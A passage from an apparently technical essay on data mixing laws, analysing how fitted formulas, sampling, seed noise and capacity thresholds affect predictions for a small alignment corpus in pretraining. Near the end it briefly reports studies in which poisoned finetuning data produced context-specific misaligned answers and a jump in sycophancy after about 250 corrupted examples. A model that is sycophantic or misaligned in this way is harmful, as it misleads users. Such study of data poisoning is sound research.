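The average R² was 0.888, well below the values for pretraining. Individual values ranged from 0.977 on XSum, which tests summarising news articles, to 0.662 on SST2, which tests labelling sentences as positive or negative. Chen and colleagues observed that the loss on tasks with short, fixed answers often stopped falling within 500 steps. After that, increasing a task's share of the data did not consistently lower its loss further.

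Part of the misfit may be noise, since each task's loss was measured on only 100 held-out examples. Tiny shares cannot be the main cause of the low R², because by the same calculation as before, each task would have been below one percent in only one or two of the 50 mixtures. The result is still a reason not to assume that a formula that works for broad sources such as code and web text will work equally well for a narrow set of instructions.

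### Tests that include a share of zero

The three-source experiment by Ye and colleagues is one of the few that clearly tested a formula on mixtures lacking a source entirely. Only 21 points on their 12.5 percent grid contain all three sources, so at least 11 of the 32 mixtures must have lacked at least one. They chose the 8 test mixtures at random, so we would expect about three or more of those to lack a source.

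| Source whose loss they predicted | Exponential law (M4) | Sum of exponentials (M1) | Guessing the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0.0365 | 0.0312 | 0.8758 |
| Books3 | 0.0074 | 0.0121 | 0.1331 |
| Pile-CC (web text) | 0.0078 | 0.0050 | 0.1045 |

The figures are average absolute errors in nats on the test mixtures. The last column gives the error of a guess halfway between the highest and lowest losses in the fitted runs, which shows roughly how much the losses vary. For every source, both formulas have errors over 90 percent smaller than the guess's. This is good evidence that an exponential can cover a range of shares that includes zero.

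No mixture had a share between zero and 12.5 percent, and the effect of 0.5 percent code, for example, could be smaller than the error of 0.0365 nats on GitHub.

Ye and colleagues may have gone below one percent in their larger experiment with seven sources, where they repeatedly halved the shares. They do not give the smallest step, but six halvings would take a share from 50 percent to 0.8 percent. They trained models of 70 million parameters on 40 mixtures. Their algorithm takes a quarter of these mixtures from candidates in which at least one source has a share of zero.

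The errors from this experiment aren't an independent test of prediction, though, because Ye and colleagues used all 40 mixtures to choose the fit. They repeatedly drew groups of 20, fitted the law to each group, and kept the group that gave the lowest error on all 40. This is a sensible way to find a good set of mixtures for the larger models that followed, but the resulting error will tend to be lower than the error on mixtures not used in the choice.

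They carried out a more direct test in continual pretraining. They trained a pretrained model of 70 million parameters further on four mixtures of Python code and the model's original data, the Pile. They then used the fitted law to predict the share of code at which the loss on the Pile would return to its starting value. When they trained a model at that share, the loss on the Pile did stay about the same. A developer could test a prediction for a 0.5 percent alignment corpus in the same way, by training a new model at that share.

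### Dai and Zheng's comparison of the formulas

Dai and Zheng compared several laws on the same 64 models, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on 25 billion tokens. They fitted the laws to some of the models and tested them on the rest. With 17 sources, every mixture must have at least one share below 6 percent, and some shares were zero. The comparison therefore covers smaller shares than the one by Shukor and colleagues.

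The next table shows how low the laws have been tested and how well they predicted there. Each figure in the second column is the average of the errors that Shukor and colleagues report separately for the four sources in their experiment. Dai and Zheng's own two models derive the loss from a theory in which sources compete for the limited capacity of the model being trained. The second adds a term for how often that model has been trained on each source.

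| Formula | MRE, 4 sources, shares of at least 10% | MRE, 17 sources, random shares | Absolute error, 17 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.17% | 2.21% | 0.052 |
| Exponential (M4) | 0.33% | 6.99% | 0.059 |
| BiMix | 1.16% | 2.96% | 0.144 |
| RegMix | 1.12% (line) | 6.48% (trees) | 0.136 |
| Dai and Zheng, capacity only | – | 2.06% | 0.051 |
| Dai and Zheng, full model | – | 1.53% | 0.034 |

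Every formula has a larger error with 17 sources, 13 times as large for the additive law and 21 times for the exponential. Smaller shares are one possible reason, and having too few runs is another. For each of the 17 sources, the exponential law needs 19 constants and the additive law needs 35, and Dai and Zheng had fewer than 64 runs to estimate them. BiMix needs only two per source, and its error grew the least. The two averages do not separate the effect of small shares from the effect of too few runs.

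The comparison is harder to interpret because Dai and Zheng left out zero-share observations for formulas that would otherwise divide by zero, including BiMix and their own full model. The test was harder for the other formulas if they also had to predict losses on missing sources. Like BiMix, the formula with the lowest error in the table gives no finite prediction for a zero-share run, so neither can be used to measure an effect relative to a share of zero.

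The ranking also depends on whether error is relative or absolute. BiMix's relative error is less than half the exponential's, but its absolute error is more than twice as large. If both figures cover the same observations, dividing a formula's absolute error by its relative error shows roughly how high the losses were where it went wrong. They were about 0.8 nats for the exponential and 4.9 nats for BiMix. The exponential's large relative error therefore comes mostly from text that the models predict very well, while BiMix tends to miss on text that they predict badly. Models are more likely to predict text badly when its source made up very little of their training data.

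Even the lowest of these averages is consistent with large errors at shares below one percent. If the mixtures were spread evenly over the simplex, about 15 percent of all shares would be below one percent. An average error of 2.21 percent could then come from an error of 10 percent on those small shares and about 0.8 percent on the rest, or from an error of 2.21 percent everywhere. Dai and Zheng could tell which is true by sorting the test errors by share, without new training runs.

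Four of the 17 sources had no separate validation text, so Dai and Zheng used the training loss for those instead. A model can have a low training loss on a small source because it has memorised some of the documents, so the comparison for these four sources may partly measure memorisation.

### Scarce data and small shares

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* draws on more than 2,000 training runs in which the target data was scarce. But scarce data can still make up a large share of the mixture if developers repeat it. For example, a corpus of 50 million tokens repeated 20 times makes up 10 percent of a run of 10 billion tokens. A law that predicts well in such cases has been tested on repeated data, but its accuracy at a share of 0.5 percent is unknown unless the runs included shares that low.

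Bethune and colleagues (2025) worked with shares of about one percent in their finetuning law, which Shukor and colleagues cite. They mixed a little of the original pretraining data into the finetuning data to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned. The small source is therefore the pretraining data, and the law predicts the loss on that data.

A model in this position has already trained on a great deal of the small source, so the one percent only has to preserve what the model has already learned, whereas an alignment corpus in pretraining has to teach it something it has seen little of. The amount of data needed to prevent forgetting may be quite different from the amount needed for new learning, so the constants in a law for forgetting cannot simply be reused to predict new learning.

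## How does sparse sampling near zero distort a fitted law?

Errors in a prediction for a rare source have several separate causes, and simple arithmetic shows how large each of them can be.

### Few random mixtures fall below one percent

Suppose a researcher draws mixtures evenly at random over the simplex. The mixtures in which a given source has a share of at least x form a smaller copy of the simplex, shrunk by a factor of 1 − x along each of its K − 1 dimensions. The chance that the source falls below x is therefore:

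P(h < x) = 1 − (1 − x)^(K−1)

With five sources, this gives a run a 3.9 percent chance of having a share below 1 percent and a 0.4 percent chance of having one below 0.1 percent. A sweep of 40 runs would average 1.6 runs below 1 percent and 0.16 below 0.1 percent. About one such sweep in five would have no runs below 1 percent.

Small shares are more common when there are more sources, because each source gets less on average. With 17 sources and 64 runs, we would expect 9.5 runs with less than 1 percent of a given source and one run with less than 0.1 percent. The other 16 shares also differ between those nine or ten runs, so a formula has to account for them before we can learn anything about the rare source from the losses.

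In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues recommend at least three runs per source, plus three more. For five sources that is 18 runs, and under even sampling any one source would fall below 1 percent in an average of only 0.7 of them. They based the rule on how close the chosen mixture came to the best one they had found, and a sweep can be good enough to choose a mixture while containing almost no information about one source near zero.

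### Sampling around natural shares can be worse

Many researchers centre their random mixtures on the natural proportions instead. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *RegMix* that a source with less than 1 percent of the available tokens can't fill a large part of a long training run. Natural proportions are a poor choice for measuring the effect of a rare source, although Chen and colleagues found them a reasonable default for finding a good mixture.

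Researchers usually draw mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that sum to one. It has a mean share for each source and a total concentration, c. Draws stay close to the means when c is high, but most give nearly everything to a few sources when c is low. Liu and colleagues multiply the natural proportions by values from 0.1 to 5.0 and use the results as the distribution's parameters, so their c ranges from 0.1 to 5.

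Under a Dirichlet distribution, the share of a single source with mean m follows a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to:

h^(cm − 1) × (1 − h)^(c(1 − m) − 1)

Take c = 1 and a mean share of 0.1 percent, so m = 0.001. The density is then proportional to h^(−0.999) (1 − h)^(−0.001), and the second factor is very close to 1 when h is small. Integrating the first factor from zero to x gives 1,000 x^0.001. The constant that makes the probabilities sum to one is almost exactly 1/1,000, which leaves a simple result:

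P(h < x) ≈ x^0.001

The probability that a draw gives the source a share below x is about x^0.001, which is 0.0001^0.001 = 0.991 for x = 0.01 percent and 0.01^0.001 = 0.995 for x = 1 percent. About 99 percent of draws therefore fall below 0.01 percent, and only about 0.5 percent fall between 0.01 and 1 percent. Most of the low draws are effectively zero, since 98 percent of draws would give the source less than one token in a run of 1 billion tokens. The mean of 0.1 percent comes almost entirely from the one draw in about 220 that exceeds 1 percent, and the source's share in those draws averages around 22 percent.

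The next table gives the same calculation for other concentrations, with even sampling over 17 sources for comparison.

| How the researcher draws the share | Below 0.01% | 0.01% to 1% | Above 1% | Expected runs from 0.01% to 1%, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, 17 sources | 0.16% | 14.69% | 85.15% | 9.4 |
| Dirichlet, mean 0.1%, c = 5 | 96.50% | 2.23% | 1.27% | 1.4 |
| Dirichlet, mean 0.1%, c = 1 | 99.08% | 0.46% | 0.46% | 0.3 |
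| Dirichlet, mean 0.1%, c = 0.1 | 99.81% | 0.05% | 0.14% | 0.03 |

A mean of 0.1 percent is realistic. Enron Emails, the smallest source in the Pile, makes up about 0.14 percent of the collection, based on the sizes Liu and colleagues list.

Some researchers also edit the mixtures they sample. For one type of sweep, Chen and colleagues set every share below 5 percent to zero and rescaled the rest, so no run had a share between zero and 5 percent. For another, they discarded every mixture in which some source had a share of zero, which removes the baseline a developer would need. The sweeps with zeros worked better for mixing 24 topics of web text, some of which may be best left out, while the sweeps without zeros worked better for seven hand-picked sources. But neither type is designed to include both a zero-share run and runs just above zero.

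### A narrow range makes the slope uncertain

If a researcher instead places all the runs near zero, the difficulty is seed noise, the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed. The seed determines the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data.

Suppose seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.005 nats, and the researcher trains five models at a share of zero and five at 0.2 percent. The standard error of the difference between the two average losses is:

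0.005 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 0.0032 nats

To get the slope, the researcher divides the difference in loss by the distance between the shares, which is 0.002. The standard error of the slope is therefore about 1.6 nats per unit of share. If the same ten runs were at shares of zero and 50 percent, the standard error would be 0.0063, or 250 times smaller.

Whether an error of 0.0032 nats is acceptable depends on the size of the effect. On the steep curve A from the earlier example, 0.2 percent of data lowers the loss by 0.118 nats, which ten runs would detect easily. On the gentle curve B, the same share lowers the loss by 0.003 nats, about one standard error. The researcher would need about 22 runs at each share to reduce the standard error to half that effect.

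### Published estimates of seed noise

Researchers rarely repeat pretraining runs. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on distributed training, reports one seed per configuration because of the cost and notes that other recent papers do the same. But a few papers have measured the noise in small models.

Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained a model of 50 million parameters on 6 billion tokens with five seeds. At the best training settings, the losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats. This noise was up to three times as large with a higher learning rate or smaller batches. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) gives a noise value for a much smaller model, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives one for a larger model trained on little data. The last column of the table applies each value to the comparison above, with five runs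 at each share.

| Estimate | Parameters | Seeds | Standard deviation (nats) | Standard error of the difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 50M | 5 | 0.0027 | 0.0017 |
| *Three-Phase Transformer* | 5.5M | 5 (initial parameters only) | 0.0033, converted from perplexity | 0.0021 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300M | 5 | 0.0082 | 0.0052 |
| GASLoC, a related training method, as cited in *SPICE* | 134M | 4 | At most 0.011 | At most 0.0070 |

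The assumed 0.005 nats lies within this range. The estimates are rough, because five runs are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely. If losses are normally distributed, a measured standard deviation of 0.0027 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.0016 to 0.0078.

They also describe ordinary validation text rather than text from a rare source, for which a researcher may have little held-out material. Ajroldi and colleagues used 204,800 sequences of about 4,096 tokens each, and estimated that the limited size of this set adds an error of only 0.0006 nats. With 1,000 such sequences, the error would be about 0.009 nats if the rare text varied as much as theirs. Those sequences would take 4.1 million tokens, most of the 5.12-million-token corpus on compassion for animals mentioned earlier. Runs tested on the same held-out text share much of this error, so it partly cancels when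 the researcher subtracts one loss from another, but it remains in any prediction of the loss itself.

Tests of behaviour can be even noisier. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers repeated the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training run on three separate sets of data. The average score over ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but scores on one commonsense benchmark differed by up to 1.7 points. Someone who judges an alignment corpus by a single narrow test should expect variation closer to 1.7 points.

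### More runs elsewhere do not correct a wrong formula

Seed noise makes the estimate vary between repeats of the same sweep, and more runs reduce this variance. A wrong functional form biases the estimate in the same direction every time, and more runs at the same shares do not remove this bias.

Suppose the truth is curve A and the researcher fits an exponential to runs at 10, 30 and 50 percent. With a hundred runs at each share, seed noise in the averages would fall to 0.0005 nats. The fit would still predict a gain of about 0.003 nats from the first 0.2 percent of data, when the true gain is 0.118. Because the extra runs would shrink the prediction's standard error, a researcher who looked only at that error would become more confident in a figure that is too low by a factor of almost 40.

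Sampling a wider range of shares also reduces one of the two errors but increases the other. Moving the upper group of runs from 0.2 to 10 percent reduces the standard error of a straight-line slope from 1.6 to 0.03. On curve B, the line's slope would then be only 18 percent too gentle, so the move is clearly worthwhile. On curve A, the line's slope would be 4.9 nats per unit of share, while the average slope over the first 0.2 percent is 59. The researcher needs runs near zero to tell which case applies, but runs there are the least informative about slope.

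### The estimated effect includes the displaced source

More runs near zero do not remove the dependence on the displaced source, and an invented linear law shows how large it can be. For the loss on alignment text, let the weights be −2 for the alignment corpus, −1 for web text and +1 for code, in nats per unit of share. Adding 1 percent of alignment text then has the following effects:

| Displaced source | Change in loss (nats) |
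|---|---|
| Web text only | −0.010 |
| Web text and code, 70 to 30 | −0.016 |
| Code only | −0.030 |

If every run in a sweep shrinks the background proportionally, the sweep can estimate only the figure in the middle row, no matter how many runs it has.

A random sweep also varies the background, which in principle lets a fit separate the sources. But the background then changes the loss far more than the alignment text does. In the same example, two runs whose split between web text and code differs by 10 percentage points are 0.2 nats apart in loss, more than 12 times the effect of 1 percent alignment text in the middle row. If the formula's estimate of the background's contribution were off by only 5 percent, the error of 0.01 nats would be almost two-thirds of that effect.

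If sources compete for model capacity, as in Dai and Zheng's theory, displacing a source that needs a lot of capacity should also leave more for the rare source than displacing one that needs little.

Fitted weights are also easy to misread because the shares must sum to one. Adding 1 to every weight in a linear law and subtracting 1 from its constant term leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data can determine only the differences between weights. Liu and colleagues use ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so normally selects the version in which the weights sum to zero. A favourable weight then means that a source helps more than the unweighted average of all the sources.

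This may partly explain a result that surprised Liu and colleagues, who present it as an example of interactions that people find hard to foresee. In their linear fits, PhilPapers, a collection of philosophy papers, appeared to help with every other source in the Pile. But PhilPapers makes up only about 0.4 percent of the Pile. If c had been 1 throughout, only about ten of their 512 small runs would have contained more than 1 percent of it, and its fitted weight would depend heavily on what else was in those runs. I would not rely much on the weight of such a small source without a sweep that deliberately varies its share.

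### Choices made during fitting

Dai and Zheng leave out zero-share observations when fitting laws that would otherwise divide by zero. This does little harm when the source is common. But if a source has a mean share of 0.1 percent in a Dirichlet sweep with c = 1, almost 98 percent of 25-billion-token runs would contain less than one token of it. Out of 64 runs, an average of about 1.5 would be left to fit its curve.

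Replacing zero with a tiny positive share keeps the other runs in the fit, but the prediction then depends on which share the researcher chooses. On curve A, the loss is 3.00 nats at zero and 2.513 at 10 percent. If the researcher replaces zero with one part in a hundred thousand and draws a power curve through these two points, the predicted loss at 0.1 percent is 2.75 nats. With one part in a billion, the prediction is 2.63. The actual value on curve A is 2.91.

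A penalty on large weights shrinks the fitted slope of a rare source more than that of a common one. In a fit with a single share as its input, ridge regression multiplies the ordinary slope by S/(S + λ), where λ is the penalty strength and S is the sum of the squared differences between the shares and their mean. Suppose there are 40 runs and λ = 0.01. If mixtures of five sources are sampled uniformly from the simplex, each source has an S of about 1.07 and keeps 99 percent of its slope. A source with shares spread evenly between zero and 1 percent has an S of about 0.0003 and keeps 3 percent, so a true slope of −2 becomes −0.06. The researcher would conclude that the source has almost no effect. Rescaling all shares to the same spread before the fit prevents this uneven shrinkage.

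In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues apply another penalty after the fit, when they search for the best mixture, and it grows as the mixture moves away from natural proportions. At their recommended strength, raising a source from a natural share of 0.1 percent to 1 percent adds about 0.0007 bits per byte (a loss counted per byte of text instead of per token) to the penalized loss. Because they average the predicted loss over 52 tasks, a source that helps with only one task has to improve that task by about 0.037 bits per byte to offset the penalty.

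Averaging error over sources can also favour a formula that predicts the rare source badly. A formula with errors of 1.5 percent on 16 common sources and 10 percent on a rare one has an average error of 2.0 percent, lower than that of a formula with an error of 2.1 percent on all 17. Chen and colleagues found that fitting each task separately gave a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and actual results, compared with 0.866 for a single fit to the average. A developer with a rare source has even more reason to fit and report its loss separately.

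How a fit weighs large errors also matters. Ajroldi and colleagues fit their law on model size and training length with a Huber loss, which protects the fit from occasional odd runs by squaring small errors but counting large ones only in proportion to their size. At their setting, an error of 10 percent counts about 200 times as much as an error of 0.1 percent, compared with 10,000 times under squared loss. In a mixing sweep, the odd runs might be the one or two at low shares that contradict the chosen formula, and a Huber loss would reduce their influence.

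### One document per training step

A model adjusts its parameters after each batch of text. If a batch holds 1 million tokens and the small source makes up 0.1 percent of the mixture, each batch contains on average about 1,000 tokens from that source, perhaps a single document. When the training software draws documents at random, about 37 percent of batches then contain none from the source, 37 percent contain one and 26 percent contain two or more. Small proxy runs often use smaller batches. In the seed experiment by Ajroldi and colleagues, the best batch size was 64 sequences, or roughly 260,000 tokens, so a 0.1 percent share would be about 260 tokens per batch.

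Random drawing also makes the actual share differ from the planned one. At a planned share of 0.1 percent, a run of 1 billion tokens should contain about 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each from the small corpus, with a standard deviation of 32 documents, or 3 percent. If the software instead draws whole sequences of 4,096 tokens from a single source, the expected count is 244 sequences and the standard deviation rises to 6 percent. On curve A, a 6 percent change in the amount of data changes the loss by about 0.0025 nats, which is close to the lowest estimates of seed noise. On curve B, the change would be too small to notice.

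The timing of the small source's documents also varies. Ajroldi and colleagues lower the learning rate over the last fifth of training, so a document seen then may affect the final model differently from one seen earlier. If a run contains only 100 documents from the small source, an average of 20 fall in the last fifth, with a standard deviation of 4. Poor shuffling makes this variation worse, since a small corpus stored in one file may reach the model within a few hundred consecutive steps. A formula that includes only shares can't account for these differences.

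Using the same seed for every run does not remove this noise, because changing the mixture changes which documents appear at which step. A run with none of the small source and a run with 0.2 percent will differ in data order even if they start from identical parameters. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, runs that differed only in data order had a standard deviation of 0.0072 nats, compared with 0.0082 when the initial parameters differed too.

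## Can a small source have no effect until its share passes a threshold?

It can, at least when the source consists of many unrelated facts. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) found that language models memorised almost nothing from such a source until its share passed a threshold, then quickly memorised much of it. The thresholds in the paper's main experiments were about 30 percent, far above the share of a typical alignment corpus. Whether a corpus at 0.5 percent could fall below a threshold depends on how often each fact or idea in it appears during training.

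### Biographies mixed with web text

Gu and colleagues generated biographies of invented people, drawing each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, so knowing one biography doesn't help a model predict another. Each time a biography came up in training, its five sentences had a new order and new wording. The researchers mixed the biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages, and trained Pythia-architecture models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. To test recall, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the sentence exactly. Random guesses would be right 0.44 percent of the time.

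The next table gives the results for models of 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies. Each figure comes from three random seeds.

| Share of biographies | Mean recall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 15% | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 25% | 0.8% | 0.0 |
| 30% | 7.3% | 2.8 |
| 35% | 27.5% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 40.4% | 3.1 |
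| 45% | 58.1% | 3.1 |

When Gu and colleagues trained 410-million-parameter models on data that included 1.28 million biographies, recall of the biographies stayed near zero up to a share of 30 percent and reached about 80 percent at 40 percent. They saw similar transitions at 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, although those runs were much shorter and used at most 20,000 biographies. When they held the share fixed and varied the model's size, recall was near zero in the smaller models and rose above 60 percent above a critical size. This critical size was lower when the share was higher.

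### Longer training does not help much

Gu and colleagues tested whether the threshold disappears with longer training, which shows the model each biography more often. Recall stayed near zero in both runs they extended. They lengthened the 70-million-parameter run at a 20 percent share from 32 to 512 billion tokens, for about 3,000 exposures per biography. They also made the corresponding 410-million-parameter run four times as long, for about 200 exposures per biography.

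Another comparison held the number of exposures fixed. Three models of 70 million parameters were trained at shares of 20, 40 and 80 percent for 64, 32 and 16 billion tokens, so each was trained on every biography about 400 times. Their recall was 0.5, 39.7 and 87.1 percent. Recall was lower when more other text came between exposures. Changing the batch size, which changes the number of biographies per training step but not per token, made little difference.

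Gu and colleagues then measured how many training steps a 70-million-parameter model needs to reach 40 percent recall. They fitted a power law (R² = 0.985) and an exponential (R² = 0.998) to the results at shares of 30 percent and above. At a share of 25 percent, just outside the fitted range, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as the power law predicted and more than twice as many as the exponential predicted. The power law predicts fewer steps than the exponential at low shares, but it still implies that a 1 percent share would need about 470,000 times as many steps as a 30 percent share. A model below the threshold might learn the biographies eventually, but training it for that long would be impractical.

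### The threshold also appears in the loss and in reasoning tasks

Exact recall can jump even if the underlying probabilities change gradually, because an answer that is almost right scores zero. Gu and colleagues therefore checked the validation loss on the biographies and found the transition there too. The transition in loss matters for data mixing laws because they predict losses.

They also found thresholds in a reasoning task. They replaced every document containing the word "slope" in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, with worked examples of finding the slope of a line through two points, then mixed the collection with FineWeb-Edu at various shares. Once the share was high enough, models began to solve new slope problems. At a share of 40 percent, one model reached 60 percent accuracy after seeing less than 5 percent of all possible problems, so it can't have simply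 memorised the answers.

In a second task, a source had an effect at less than 0.01 percent of all training tokens. Gu and colleagues added to OpenWebMath 3 million tokens of examples in which the model finds the largest of 30 numbers, which made up less than 0.02 percent of that dataset. When OpenWebMath was half of the mixture, a model of 70 million parameters reached 60 percent accuracy on the task. Models failed at lower shares of OpenWebMath, so there was still a threshold, but it was thousands of times lower than for the biographies. Every example teaches the same procedure, whereas the model has to learn each biography separately.

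### Capacity goes where it lowers the loss most

Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to the limited amount of information a model can store, which is its capacity. They compare training to packing a knapsack. The best way to fill a small bag is to take the items worth most per kilogram, and a well-trained model similarly uses its capacity for whatever lowers the total loss most.

Let r be the share of the biographies (h elsewhere), p the frequency of each fact within them, and M the model's capacity in bits. One bit spent on the facts lowers the total loss by rp. If the best achievable loss on web text is C + A/M^α, a model that spends all its capacity on web text gains (1 − r)αA/M^(α+1) from the last bit. The facts are worth learning only if they offer more than this, so the threshold is where the two gains are equal:

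r/(1 − r) = αA / (p M^(α+1))

All the biographies are equally frequent, so they all become worth learning at about the same share, which makes the transition sharp. The equation also explains why a model with enough capacity for every biography may learn none of them, because using all of that capacity on the web text reduces the loss more.

Chang and colleagues (2024), whom Gu and colleagues cite, suggested a competing explanation: a model may fail to learn rare facts because it forgets them between exposures. Forgetting could also explain why 400 exposures worked at one share and not at another. The capacity theory has the advantage of predicting how the threshold should change with model size, and Gu and colleagues tested that prediction.

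### Larger models have lower thresholds

According to the equation, the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact should be inversely proportional to M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues tested this with a training mixture that was 1 percent biographies. They divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, some much more frequent than others, and went from the most frequent group to the least until recall fell below 80 percent. The frequency of the group where this happened was inversely proportional to model size to the power of 1.152. Their fit to the web text gave α = 0.283, so the theory predicts an exponent of 1.283. A model with ten times as many parameters can learn facts that are 14 times rarer according to the measured exponent, or 19 times rarer according to the predicted one.

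Compared with a person in the 320,000-biography experiment at a 30 percent share, I calculate that a person in the most frequent group appeared about 44 times as often and a person in the least frequent group about 1/23 as often. A single 1 percent source can therefore contain some facts whose frequency is far above a model's threshold and others whose frequency is far below it.

Gu and colleagues ran a test on real data with PopQA, which has 14,000 questions about facts from Wikidata. They estimated how common each fact was from the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models reached 60 percent accuracy on less popular facts. The relation between model size and this popularity threshold was roughly a power law, but its slope differed between families. Gu and colleagues also estimated the size of GPT-4 from its answers, using a fit across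 30 models, and got a 95 percent confidence interval of 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

The PopQA test supports the link with model size, but it is weak evidence for a sharp threshold because a smooth curve can also have a point where accuracy reaches 60 percent. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of how well models recall references on common and rare topics, defines its recall threshold as the midpoint of a smooth S-shaped curve. It notes that only controlled pretraining experiments could show that topic frequency causes the difference in recall.

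*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports something closer to a threshold in ordinary pretraining. Small models failed to learn a comparison task when examples were too sparse. In the OLMo-2 family of openly documented models, the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never learned to compare entities correctly, while the 13-billion model learned to after about a trillion tokens and the 32-billion model learned sooner.

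### A threshold from Dai and Zheng's equations

In the theory of Dai and Zheng, the sources that compete for capacity contain skills of unequal frequency. Common skills, such as basic grammar, belong to every source, while rarer skills belong to only one. A model learns the skills of source i in order of frequency, up to a cutoff x_i. It chooses the cutoffs to minimise the total training loss:

minimise Σ h_i c_i x_i^(−b_i), subject to Σ (x_i − H) ≤ N − H and x_i ≥ H

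The symbols have the following meanings:

- h_i is the share of source i.
- c_i is the loss that the model incurs on a skill it hasn't learned.
- b_i describes how quickly the skills of source i become rarer. A higher value means that a few skills account for more of the text.
- H is the number of skills common to all sources, which the model always learns.
- N is the total number of skills the model can learn.

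Now consider a small source with share h and constants b and c. The following threshold is a derivation from Dai and Zheng's equations rather than a result that they report. Raising the cutoff x slightly lowers the training loss by h b c x^(−(b+1)) per unit of capacity. Let λ be the gain from the last unit of capacity used elsewhere. The first specialised skill of the small source, just beyond H, offers a gain of h b c H^(−(b+1)). If this is no greater than λ, the model learns only the common skills. The source therefore gets no capacity for its specialised content when:

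h ≤ λ H^(b+1) / (b c)

Below this threshold share, the predicted loss on the source is constant. The loss begins to fall as soon as the share exceeds the threshold, so a plot of loss against share bends there without a sudden drop. The biographies produce a sharper transition because their facts are all equally frequent. In a source whose skills differ in frequency, the most common skill crosses the threshold first.

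The multiplier λ falls as models grow because a large model has already learned the common skills, and its last unit of capacity goes to something rare that lowers the loss only a little. This is easiest to see when web text is the only other source and has the same b and c. At the threshold, the web text takes all the capacity, and the condition becomes:

h/(1 − h) = (H/N)^(b+1)

With b = 0.3, the threshold share is 4.8 percent if the common skills take up a tenth of the capacity, and 0.25 percent if they take up a hundredth. The exponent b + 1 plays the same role here as α + 1 does in Gu and colleagues' equation. But no one has measured H for a real model, and Dai and Zheng don't list it among the constants for their fits, so a developer can't use these numbers to find the threshold.

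Dai and Zheng's proofs do not cover a source that has no effect below a threshold. Dai and Zheng assume that the trained model is large enough to give every source some capacity, and that each source has a minimum share, with 1 percent as their example. The extra term in their full model keeps falling as the share rises, which would hide a flat stretch. That term comes from adding up errors over the specialised skills that the trained model learns, but it learns no such skills below the threshold.

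### Why an alignment corpus may have a much lower threshold

An alignment corpus usually repeats a limited number of ideas in many situations. In Gu and colleagues' equation, the threshold depends on p, the frequency of each fact within the source. With fewer facts, each takes up more of the source, so the threshold share is lower. The next table applies the equation to the 70-million-parameter model. It takes 30 percent as the threshold for 320,000 biographies, based on an experiment, and calculates the other thresholds from that value.

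| Independent facts in the source | Threshold share |
|---|---|
| 320,000 | 30% |
| 32,000 | 4.1% |
| 3,200 | 0.43% |
| 320 | 0.043% |

How often a fact from the corpus that Tice and colleagues built from 2,671 test questions appears in training depends on what counts as a fact. Their figures imply that the corpus's 5 billion tokens contain about 6.8 million documents. If the main idea is that an AI system takes the aligned option, it appears in every document, or about once every 75,000 training tokens. In the biography experiment, each person appeared about once every 107 million tokens at a 30 percent share, which was near the threshold. The main idea is therefore about 1,400 times as frequent as one of those biographies. But the situation in any one question appears only about once every 200 million tokens, roughly half as often as such a biography. A small model might learn the general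 idea but none of the details specific to each question.

There may be no threshold for ideas that the background mix already teaches. Web text contains plenty of material about honesty and harm, so a model has probably already devoted some capacity to these concepts, whereas the equation assumes the two sources share no information. Gu and colleagues also expect less obvious transitions in varied data, where some content is easier to learn than the rest. A threshold is more likely for content specific to the alignment corpus, such as a particular developer's exact rules.

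The choice of test can also create an apparent threshold in behaviour. In the finetuning experiments of *Conditional misalignment* (2026), 10 to 30 percent of the recipes in the training data were poisonous fish dishes. Models gave no misaligned answers to general questions at any of these shares, but in contexts related to fish or the sea, they gave more misaligned answers as the share rose. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) reports a jump in sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, at about 250 corrupted training examples. That threshold is a number of examples, so converting it to a pretraining share requires further assumptions.

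### Two ways to get above a threshold

If a source is below its threshold, a developer can raise its share, but this displaces other data. Gu and colleagues tested two ways of making each fact appear more often without changing the source's share.

One is subsampling, or discarding part of the source at random and repeating the rest more often. The next table gives results for models of 410 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens. The last column compares the average score on five general benchmarks with that of a model trained on no biographies. Recall is always lower than the fraction of biographies kept, so it appears to be measured over all 1.28 million people, including those whose biographies the researchers discarded.

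| Share | Biographies kept | Recall | Change in benchmark score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All 1.28 million | 0.42% | −0.58 |
| 30% | All 1.28 million | 0.45% | −2.09 |
| 20% | 800,000 | 1.22% | −1.34 |
| 20% | 720,000 | 39.81% | −1.10 |
| 20% | 640,000 | 37.46% | −1.02 |
| 20% | 320,000 | 23.53% | −0.90 |

Reducing the set from 800,000 to 720,000 biographies raised recall from about 1 percent to 40 percent. This result also allows a rough check of the theory. If the threshold size at a 20 percent share lies between those two sizes, the equation gives a threshold share of 29 to 31 percent for the full set. In the experiments, models trained on the full set failed at a 30 percent share and succeeded at 40 percent.

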